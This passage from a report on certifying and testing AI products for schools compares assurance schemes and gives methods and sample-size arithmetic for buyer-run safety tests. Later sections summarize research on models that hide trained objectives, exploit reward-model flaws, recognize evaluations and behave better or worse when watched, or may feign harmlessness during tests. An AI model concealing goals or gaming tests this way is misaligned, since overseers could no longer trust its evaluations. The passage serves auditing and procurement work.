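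Making certification compulsory would remove this selection effect, but if the scheme mainly checked paperwork, nearly every product would pass, and certificates would not help schools tell safe products from unsafe ones.

#### Reactions

In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK conference*, delivered before the consultation, the minister said that Microsoft, Pearson and BESA, the trade association for education suppliers, were working with the Department to meet its standards. A voluntary scheme has the least effect on companies that are already willing to meet the standards. Davies said that many of the January 2026 additions came out of discussions with students, so the standards have some support from the people who have to use the products.

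A week before the consultation opened, an education minister warned of an edtech "Wild West" and the government was looking at a code of practice for products, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026). The government's tone had been different in an earlier debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, when it rejected amendments that would have set standards for classroom technology and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticized the lack of any commitment to clear, enforceable standards. The November plan is broader than the government's earlier offer because it also covers products without generative AI, but it meets 5Rights' demand for enforceability only if ministers carry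 out their threat to legislate.

The UK Safer Internet Centre's *DfE Launches Consultation into Certification Scheme for EdTech and AI Products* (2026), published the day after the launch, says the Centre has long argued for clear standards and independent assurance. The Centre has a stake in the outcome because it already accredits school filters, which the government's scheme would also cover. It also knows from experience how much help schools need with such products, and the statement Powell published asks for more support for schools, "not just more expectations".

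### What the EDDS audits measured

The EDDS Institute's audits of ten platforms show what a school might get from an outside assessor that looks beyond documents. The auditors assessed eight areas, including cybersecurity, safeguarding and the governance of AI, and marked requirements as demonstrated, partial or not evidenced. Unlike on a checklist that adds up points, a strong result in one area could not make up for a failure in another.

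Each audit ended in a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, but the institute didn't tell Parliament how many platforms got each result. The institute, which stands to benefit from more auditing, concluded that schools have no reliable way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones when adopting them. Auditing ten platforms can show that widely used products have serious gaps, but ten is too few to show how common those gaps are across the market.

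The institute keeps the suppliers anonymous, citing legal and commercial sensitivity and the need to protect its independence. Anonymity probably made it easier to publish, but it removes most of the value for buyers, because a school can't find out whether its own platform was one of the ten.

The submission includes two example scorecards, but they are hard to interpret. Vendor A, which makes games for practicing math and spelling, scores "Strong" for legal compliance, data governance and cybersecurity, yet its listed risks include an incomplete data protection impact assessment and limited records of penetration testing. A head teacher would have to guess whether "Strong" refers to the controls and the risks refer to the paperwork.

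Vendor B's platform records young children's attendance, development and safeguarding information. Its AI features summarize activity logs, help write reports on children's development and answer teachers' questions. In the scorecard's column for the strength of controls, safeguarding is rated "Moderate-to-High (AI influence)", which could mean the controls are fairly good or the risk is fairly high. The scorecard also lists the AI's interpretations of children's behavior as a risk but gives no error rate. If the AI describes a shy four-year-old as developmentally delayed, the error could affect the child for years. An auditor could estimate the error rate by giving the same logs to experienced teachers and comparing their summaries with the AI's.

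### Schemes with two levels of checking

Some certification schemes offer a cheap level, in which the supplier mostly describes itself, and a more expensive one, in which somebody checks the supplier's claims.

#### School filters

The UK Safer Internet Centre first defined "appropriate filtering" in 2016 and reviews the definition every year. Suppliers can complete a form based on it, which the Centre publishes. Under the instructions in Netsweeper's *Appropriate Filtering Provider Response* (2025), for example, a supplier marks an item green where it "is able to confirm that their service fully meets the issue", so a green mark means the supplier is confident that it does.

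In 2024 the Centre added accreditation, and the first accredited filters were Lightspeed Systems, Netsweeper and Smoothwall (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2024). Netsweeper has both accreditation and a self-completed form, so a self-completed form is not a sign that a supplier has something to hide. The first companies to volunteer for the tougher check were probably among those most confident of passing, so if their filters perform better, accreditation may not be the reason.

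The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Filtering accreditation scheme and provider responses* tells schools that no filter, even an accredited one, is 100% effective, and that they must install theirs correctly and check that it works. SWGfL, the charity that runs the accreditation scheme, built a website that makes part of this easy by testing a school's connection. According to SWGfL's *Online Harms White Paper Response*, the site checks whether the connection blocks two official lists, one of web addresses containing illegal images of child sexual abuse and one from the police counterterrorism unit that deals with online material. It then shows a pass or a fail.

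This divides the work sensibly. Experts maintain the lists and write the test, and a school secretary can run it in a minute. Because it runs on the school's own network, it can detect a good filter that was installed badly. A chatbot test would be harder to package because a bad reply is often harder to recognize than a blocked address. But the same division of labor could work if the central team supplied the conversations and graded the replies.

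#### Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five areas of basic security: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organization fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers but doesn't normally test the organization's systems. For Cyber Essentials Plus, which has the same requirements, an assessor also scans the network and tests a sample of devices, for instance by checking whether they block harmless files that imitate malware. Both certificates last a year.

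The government says that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. That would make the others 12.5 times as likely to claim, a far stronger link than any single answer had in Marsh McLennan's data. Five sets of controls together may well prevent more claims than one set, but careful organizations are probably also more likely to seek a certificate. Some need the certificate to win government contracts, which weakens this selection effect without removing it.

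The figure also doesn't show how much the technical tests add, which a buyer needs to know when deciding which level to ask for. The scheme could measure this by giving the Plus tests for free to 200 randomly chosen organizations that had just passed the questionnaire. If 60 failed, a buyer would know that about 30% of basic certificates went to organizations that did not meet the requirements when tested. A scheme for AI products could do the same from its first year, at much lower cost than testing every product.

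#### Australia and New Zealand

Safer Technologies 4 Schools falls between certification and buyer self-assessment. Education Services Australia, a company owned by Australia's education ministers, runs the scheme, which education authorities in Australia and New Zealand share. A supplier answers a detailed questionnaire about security, privacy, online safety and other subjects, and attaches evidence. A central team reviews the answers, asks for more information where they are weak, and writes a report on the remaining risks and how to reduce them. Schools and their authorities then decide whether to use the product.

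A central review team removes most of the duplicated reading, and because the same trained people read every supplier's answers, scores should be more consistent than if each school did its own review. The team's reports can also be more useful than a certificate, because a school can act on advice to switch off a chat feature or leave out pupils' surnames. But the team still depends largely on what the supplier tells it, so it could accept a sincere but wrong answer about self-harm just as a busy school would.

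### Where EU law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act relies more on supplier self-assessment than its reputation suggests. In education, it classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should receive, or detect cheating in exams. A chatbot that grades pupils and uses the grades to steer their lessons is probably high-risk, while one that only explains fractions may not be.

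Even for high-risk systems in education, the supplier can do the whole assessment. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules. The Act requires an outside organization, called a notified body, mainly in two situations:

- The system uses biometrics, for example to recognize faces at a distance, and the supplier has not fully applied standards that the EU recognizes.
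- The AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, whose own safety rules require an outside assessment.

A school that sees a CE mark on an exam-grading system may wrongly assume that someone other than the supplier has tested it. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so the school can check.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. EU lawmakers later agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules. Schools will have to wait until December 2027 for even the supplier's own declaration.

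A supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. A supplier that replaces the model behind a grading tool must therefore decide whether the change is substantial, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't, because it would then avoid another assessment. Regulators can disagree later, but only if they notice the change.

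### Choosing and combining the routes

Certification makes most sense for a popular product that could do rare but serious harm. For example, finding the failures of a tutoring chatbot used by thousands of children takes more conversations than any one school can grade. Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025) argues for certification on the grounds that districts should not have to rely on developers' marketing promises. The US nonprofit designed its certificate with 39 people, including district leaders, school staff and AI researchers, which is a good way to bring buyers' knowledge into a central standard. But Digital Promise says it aims to identify products whose makers have taken "appropriate steps to mitigate risks", and a supplier can take sensible steps and still sell a chatbot that replies badly.

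Buyer self-assessment is the better choice when few schools want the product, when mistakes are easy to see and correct, or when safety depends mainly on how the school uses it. A teacher who asks an AI tool for quiz questions and reads them before class already checks every output, so paying specialists £32,000 to assess that tool would be a poor use of money. A school also has to do its own assessment when the available certificate covers something else, such as information security.

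For most classroom chatbots, combining certification with self-assessment would be better than using either alone. The central team would test each new version, publish the failure rates and transcripts, and give schools a short set of conversations to run with their own settings. Schools would report any worrying replies to the team.

Such local checks could be useful even if each one were weak. Suppose the central team has wrongly passed an unsafe chatbot, and each of 1,000 schools has only a 1% chance of spotting the problem. If the schools ran different conversations, about ten would spot it, and the chance that none would is less than one in 20,000. Some schools would also report harmless replies by mistake, so the number of reports alone might not distinguish an unsafe chatbot from a safe one. But if each report came with a transcript, the central team could find out by reading ten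 conversations in an afternoon.

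## What non-experts find and miss when they test AI systems

A school's local check can help only if someone without AI training has some chance of noticing a fault. Researchers have rarely measured that chance, but their work shows which faults ordinary people notice and which take more time, planning or access than a buyer usually has.

### Faults that users find on their own

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews seemed to keep white faces more often than Black ones. They didn't need to know how the software worked to test this. They posted tall pictures with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, and looked at which face the preview kept.

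*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) named this kind of testing. Based on several real cases, it argues that even users who know little about the underlying algorithms can find faults that organized audits miss. This is partly because users get into situations that auditors don't think of. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), some harmful behavior appears, or is recognizable as harmful, only when people use a system in a particular setting. DeVos and colleagues (2022) studied users through interviews, diaries and workshops, and found that people's own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked. This fits the story of the English learners who were the first to notice an AI tool misreading them.

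A collection of successes can't provide a detection rate, because it leaves out the faults that nobody noticed. The Twitter users were also a very large group testing a product already in use, whereas a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot may have three teachers and an afternoon to test it.

Users can also misjudge the size of a fault. When Twitter's researchers tested the cropping software systematically, they found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favor of women over men. The users were right about the bias, but the most widely shared examples made it look bigger than it was, because people had little reason to post a picture that the software had cropped fairly. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out that the many users in such an audit may have no explicit or consistent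 goal, which makes it unlikely that anyone is counting the harmless results.

### Laypeople with instructions

Red teaming means trying to provoke bad behavior from a model before real users come across it. Some red teamers are experts, and others are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

In a large early study by Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to try to get AI models to say something harmful. The workers made 38,961 attempts. Each was a conversation in which they chose the worse of two replies at every turn and rated their own success at the end. They collected many bad replies, which shows that people without AI training can provoke bad behavior when asked to and given a method. But the study can't show what share of the models' faults they found, because nobody knew how many there were.

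It is hard to find published studies that compare lay and expert testers on the same AI system and give a detection rate for each group. This gap is serious because a buyer's staff are in much the same position as the crowdworkers, but usually without a researcher's plan to follow.

### Three talking toys

The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys and talked to them, much as a cautious parent might (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). It fully tested three: Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy; and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model. The fourth could not keep an internet connection.

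Some faults appeared right away, and parents could find them by asking one question. When the researchers asked about dangerous household objects, Kumma's replies included likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3 gave locations for matches and plastic bags, even though the researchers had set the child's age to 5. Parents could also easily discover how Miko 3 responds to a goodbye. It sometimes urged the researchers to stay, and when one asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be "very sad".

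The results for sex and drugs were different. Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge questions on these topics or refer the child to an adult, although Kumma often gave a little information first. The researchers then tried conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 could hardly hold a long conversation because it usually did not retain a prompt after answering it. Kumma became sexually explicit and introduced topics that the researchers had not raised. A parent who had tried each toy for five minutes might have thought Kumma slightly less safe than the others, but would have had little reason to expect sexually explicit conversation.

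The researchers were consumer advocates rather than AI engineers, but PIRG had already tested chatbots that acted as therapists. The researchers knew that safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, especially when a user approaches a topic gradually. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model was Kumma's default, had acknowledged this problem that August. The test therefore shows what people without technical training can find with a good plan, and a parent without such help would probably find less.

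Murray and colleagues admit that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. In the most explicit conversation, the researcher kept returning to sexual topics, so the result is less alarming as a prediction of what a typical child would hear. But a child could still start such a conversation by repeating a single word heard on the playground.

Long conversations also limit how many tests a buyer can run. A school with two hours could run 40 three-minute conversations, but only two that last an hour. Buyers can sometimes save time by testing the product's memory. One researcher told Miko 3 his favorite color and immediately asked what it was, and the robot couldn't answer correctly. A chatbot with so little memory has less opportunity to drift over an hour.

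PIRG's findings apply to particular settings at a particular time. Kumma's owners could switch to a different model, and the bear described in detail how to light a match when using one from Mistral. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) reports that FoloToy later changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. A parent who bought the bear after reading the warning may therefore have received a different product. The toys' replies also varied between attempts, and PIRG presented its examples as a sample, without failure rates.

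When Common Sense Media tested AI toys, it judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children, as reported in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The figure depends on what the testers asked, so a child who talks mainly about dinosaurs would probably hear fewer unsuitable responses, and an upset child might hear more.

Everyday use would reveal few of these faults. In a press release from NYPIRG (2025), PIRG's New York counterpart, Murray pointed out that parents know at once when a toy breaks, but not necessarily when a chatbot talks to their child in a way they would object to. A four-year-old may not realize that anything is wrong, and the parents may be in another room.

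### Behavior plans for students with different names

Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment of AI assistants for teachers found racial bias that no single conversation would have revealed. The organization tested tools from Google Gemini and MagicSchool that suggest how to respond to a student's difficult behavior, Education Week reported. It varied the students' names and compared the results. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the plans were more punitive for students with Black-coded names and more supportive for students the tools perceived as white. For instance, white-coded names got strategies focused on de-escalation, while Black-coded names got recommendations for "immediate" responses, according to Privacy International's piece of the same title.

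A teacher who requests one plan for one student is unlikely to see a problem, because responding immediately is sometimes good advice. Comparing two plans helps very little. Suppose a tool recommends de-escalation in 80% of its plans for white-coded names and 60% of its plans for Black-coded names. If a teacher generates one plan of each kind, the two will agree on this point 56% of the time. Another 12% of the time, only the plan for the Black-coded name will recommend de-escalation, so the teacher might suspect the opposite bias. The teacher would have to compare many plans to see the real difference, and even more if the difference were smaller.

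A school secretary could enter the same description under a long list of names without any special skill. The hard parts are suspecting that names matter, keeping everything else the same and deciding which plans count as punitive. Common Sense Media designs its tests with experts in child development, mental health and school education, and brings in other specialists for new test plans. As with the toys, the test shows what people can find when an expert has told them what to compare.

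Both companies said they could not recreate the findings. The tools may have changed since the test, or the companies may have used different prompts, run too few of them or graded the plans differently. The original difference may also have been partly chance. A school can't tell which explanation is right without the full set of plans, so buyers should ask testers for the tools' outputs as well as the test's conclusions.

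The same assessment also found much more obvious faults, such as activities based on harmful stereotypes and lesson plans that failed to debunk a false rumor about Haitian immigrants eating pets. A teacher who reads the material before class has a good chance of catching these. Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week that the subtler problems were potentially more concerning because teachers could miss them more easily.

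A school can also avoid some tests by switching off a feature, which may be easier than finding out whether it is biased. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behavior plans at all, because these plans require information gathered from several sources over a long time.

### What reveals each kind of fault

The table sorts unsafe behavior by the least that someone would need in order to notice it.

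| What reveals the fault | Example | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A toy tells a child where to look for knives | Anyone who asks, though perhaps not on the first try |
| A long conversation | A toy gradually becomes sexually explicit | Anyone with an hour to spare and a reason to persist |
| A comparison of many outputs | Behavior plans are harsher for students with Black-coded names | Anyone with a good plan and a way to record the results |
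| Specialist knowledge | A warm reply misses a teenager's hint about suicide | A clinician, or a layperson with a clinician's grading guide |
| Access to the model's internals or training data | A model has a hidden aim that it conceals in conversation | Usually only the developer or researchers it has let in |

These categories can overlap. For example, a chatbot might handle hints of self-harm badly only after half an hour of conversation, and only with some pupils. To detect this, a tester would need a clinician's knowledge, long conversations and a comparison across pupils.

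Non-experts in AI can have other specialist knowledge that helps them test it. New York City's lawyers could have checked the city's business chatbot, and parents may know things that AI companies don't. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, names five standard sets of red-teaming prompts that exist only in English. It says human red teamers can contribute contextual and cultural judgment that automated systems lack, but are particularly scarce for these languages. A school with Yoruba-speaking families could therefore find faults that a well-funded laboratory had missed. The families would still need guidance on what to try, because fluency alone won't prompt them to ask about medicines or self-harm.

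### Searching for a hidden objective

The hardest faults to find are those that a model conceals. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested in 2025 whether people could find one. Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which the organizers plant a fault and teams search for it.

Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's replies during training, even when flaws in those programs made them reward bad answers. The model also learned not to reveal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, did not.

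One team's failure is weak evidence, since another team with the same access might have succeeded. Still, this team consisted of AI researchers who knew that something was wrong with the model. A district officer would have the same access but much less training, and no warning that anything was wrong.

#### Newer auditing tests

More recent research replaced the human teams with AI, which can repeat the search hundreds of times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then chatted with each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right.

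With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs, but its success varied widely by behavior. It identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. It also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with the user, because the models did these things in ordinary replies. This is encouraging for schools, which have good reason to worry about chatbots that flatter pupils or encourage them to get attached.

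Access to the models' internals helped less than the auditing game might suggest. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining internals improved the results for some models, but overall they did worse than the best tools that didn't examine internals. On the models that were hardest to audit, extra tools often made the investigator less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't separate it from noise.

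So a buyer without access to a model's internals can still find some concealed faults, but probably less often than the investigator's 35.5%. The investigator knew that each model had a concealed fault, and it was allowed ten guesses. A school with ten suspicions would still have to find out which of them, if any, was true. The best tool also needed a kind of access to the model that classroom products don't normally offer. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model might well do better.

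Sheshadri and colleagues have released these models, so researchers could also use them to study lay testers. They could ask 50 teachers and 50 AI specialists to chat with each model, then compare how many hidden behaviors the two groups found.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. It reports a strong correlation, 0.79, between how often such a model put its planted bias into words and how often an AI auditor found the bias from outside. This suggests that a bias is easier to find when it shows up in what the model says. Chatting with an AI tutor is therefore a reasonable way to find out that it praises everything a pupil writes, but a much weaker way to find out that it gives some pupils slightly worse hints and never mentions why.

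### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test may not show how a model behaves in normal use, because the model may recognize it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is now common among leading models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for it. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

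A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the model's choices by using tools that examine its internals during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which fairly criticizes Anthropic's report on the model for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

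The answer seems to depend on the model and the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

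An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves.

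A test can make a product look better or worse than it is. For example, a school might set up an artificial situation to test whether a tutoring agent respects its permissions, then reject a good product because the agent misunderstood what the school wanted.

Reading the transcripts may not reveal that a model identified a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, reports AISI's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified 72% of tests and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Buyers also tend to see less than AISI does, because many products hide the model's reasoning.

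Choosing a product built on a different company's model may not help for long. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In its reasoning, DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional.

#### How much a clean result is worth to a buyer

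Evaluation awareness probably matters little when a teacher asks a chatbot to explain fractions, since a pupil might type the same question. It matters more when the teacher invents a crisis and describes it in an adult's careful prose. A model is therefore likely to recognize tests for the most serious harms more easily than other tests.

Peralice's figures show how much an agent's ability to recognize a test could affect the results of a small one. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 34% of normal runs, and a buyer tests it 20 times. If it misbehaves at the same rate during the test, the chance that all 20 runs are clean is about one in 4,000. If it recognizes the test and misbehaves in only 7% of runs, the chance rises to 23%. A tutoring chatbot may show a much smaller difference, or none, but the buyer has no easy way to find out.

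Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, is concerned about a worse case, in which a model deliberately appears harmless during a test and behaves differently once people are using it. A buyer can't rule this out by repeating the test, because the model could behave well every time. UK AISI has better access and far more expertise than any school, and it still advises caution in interpreting its own results, partly because of evaluation awareness. Buyers also can't assume that somebody will notice the problem later. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents in use are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

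A clean result is still useful evidence about faults that appear in ordinary replies, particularly if the testers wrote as pupils would and used the version on sale. It is weak evidence about long conversations if nobody held one, and about bias if nobody compared the outputs. It is close to no evidence about behavior that a model conceals. If a pupil later reports a frightening reply, 20 clean test conversations give little reason to doubt the pupil.

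## Designing a behavioral test that a buyer can run

A school district can test a tutoring chatbot with a counselor, a few teachers and a spreadsheet. With about two weeks of one person's time, the district has a good chance of finding failures that happen in roughly one in 50 conversations. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations takes thousands of trials to find, so districts would have to share that work.

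### Writing the test

The district should start by naming the behavior it won't accept. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes two ways to do this in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). A buyer can work down from a long list of known risks, or begin with what matters to the people the product affects. The second is quicker and probably suits a school better. A counselor, a teacher of English learners and a technician might agree on five behaviors:

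- mishandling a hint about self-harm;
- encouraging a student to rely on the chatbot instead of people;
- giving harsher feedback to some groups of students;
- teaching something false with confidence;
- acting without permission, for example by submitting an assignment.

The district should write a criterion for each behavior before anyone sees a reply. "Responds appropriately to distress" leaves too much to the grader's judgment. The district could decide that a reply to a hint about self-harm fails if it ignores the hint, describes methods, promises secrecy or doesn't direct the student to a trusted adult or crisis line. A clinician should check the wording. If the product is an agent, the grader should also check the gradebook, because an agent may report that it submitted no grades when it did.

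#### Scenarios from local use

Good scenarios are hard to find. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organizations using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Thirteen of the 17 organizations had trouble finding or creating relevant test data, according to the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

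Buyers can help write test prompts even if they know nothing about AI. One participant, Fourtitude, makes customer service chatbots for Malaysian public agencies and utilities. It wrote sample prompts about local religious and cultural sensitivities, and the testers built their attacks from those. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that this made the tests more relevant and efficient. In a school district, a counselor knows the slang that local students use for self-harm, and a math teacher knows what students ask the night before an exam. If the district has chat logs from a trial, staff can base prompts on the questions students asked, but they should reword them so that no student's words end up in a test file.

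Some test conversations should be long. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which its researchers set up ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers worked from a list of 20 questions and talked to the chatbot for two hours. One harmful reply came after two minutes and another after 40. The model is now old, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the design is easy to copy, and a character with a problem gives the tester a reason to keep talking.

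Other prompts should come in pairs that differ in one detail. A teacher could submit the same essay under two names and compare the feedback. IMDA also suggests indirect cues, such as a mention of caring for relatives, because a model may infer personal traits that the prompt doesn't state. Graders should read the explanations as well as the marks, because the essay could get the same grade under both names but be called "surprisingly" good under only one.

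The test also needs harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all would pass many safety tests but could not help a class discuss the ending of *Romeo and Juliet*.

#### The product as students will use it

Testers should log in with a student account, on a school device, with the settings the district plans to use. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a health chatbot, notes that testing an application differs significantly from testing a model, partly because the application has other components that can fail.

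The setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering can greatly affect its reliability. Kelly and colleagues varied it on their simple puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got every version right on every try for 67.6% of the puzzles at the highest setting, but for only 35.3% at low effort. A supplier that turned this setting down to save money could therefore sell a much less reliable tutor without changing the model's name. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 percentage points, so a buyer can't assume that the effect will be large or small.

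### How many conversations to run

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of *n* conversations shows a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of seeing one, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The hours in the table are based on three minutes to run and grade each conversation.

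| Failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Hours | Chance of seeing one in 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 92% |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 15 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A test of this size is a sensible way to find common faults, but 50 clean replies are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

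By the same formula, if the district runs 300 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%. If 10,000 students each had 20 conversations a year, a 1% rate would mean 2,000 failures in 200,000 conversations.

Even professionals get this calculation wrong. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, the co-founder of a testing company wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeated the figure in a footnote. The formula gives about 92,000 prompts. With 10,000, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is 63%.

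#### Why one try is not enough

Kelly and colleagues' results show that single tries can make two models look more alike than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the puzzles correctly on a single try, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2%. On the stricter measure, with four versions of each puzzle and four tries at each version, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 29.4. Some of the gap came from needless refusals rather than wrong answers, but counting the refusals as correct would raise Opus 5.5's score only to 67.4%.

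A district should repeat each scenario. If a chatbot mishandles a particular hint about self-harm 20% of the time, three tries have a 49% chance of revealing the problem and ten have an 89% chance.

Repeating a question in the same words isn't enough, though. Among the 12 best models, most of the puzzles that gave a model trouble did so in only one of their four versions, and the model solved the other three every time. A tester who picked one version at random would have missed such a fault three times out of four, however often they repeated that version. Safety failures may not follow the same pattern, but including several wordings of students' questions takes little effort.

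#### Similar conversations count for less

The formula assumes that each conversation is a fresh chance to see a failure. Ten versions of one scenario are not, because a chatbot that handles the first well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group.

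If the district runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 conversations then provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations is roughly 56%, compared with 95% if all 300 were independent. Running 100 scenarios three times each would also take 300 conversations, but they would provide about as much information as 188 independent ones.

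Nobody knows the correlation for a new test in advance. Kelly and colleagues found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for versions of the same puzzle among the 12 best models. At those values, 300 trials in groups of ten would give about as much information as 107 to 166 independent trials. The district can estimate the correlation for its own test from a first round of testing. Until then, it should favor more scenarios over more repeats.

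#### Comparing two groups of students

Suppose a chatbot writes harsh feedback on 20% of essays from one group and 30% from another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of outputs needed from each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 per group. Detecting the difference in the earlier example, where behavior plans recommended de-escalation for 80% of one group and 60% of the other, would require only about 80 per group. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would require about 1,090 per group.

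Using the same essays for both groups can reduce the work. If 15% of the essays got harsh feedback only under the second group's names and 5% only under the first group's, about 155 pairs would be enough. The reduction depends on how consistent the chatbot is, so the district should plan for 290, though it may need fewer.

### Setting the pass mark

IMDA advises organizations to set the pass mark before testing so that they don't change it after seeing the results. This matters for a school that has already announced the product to parents.

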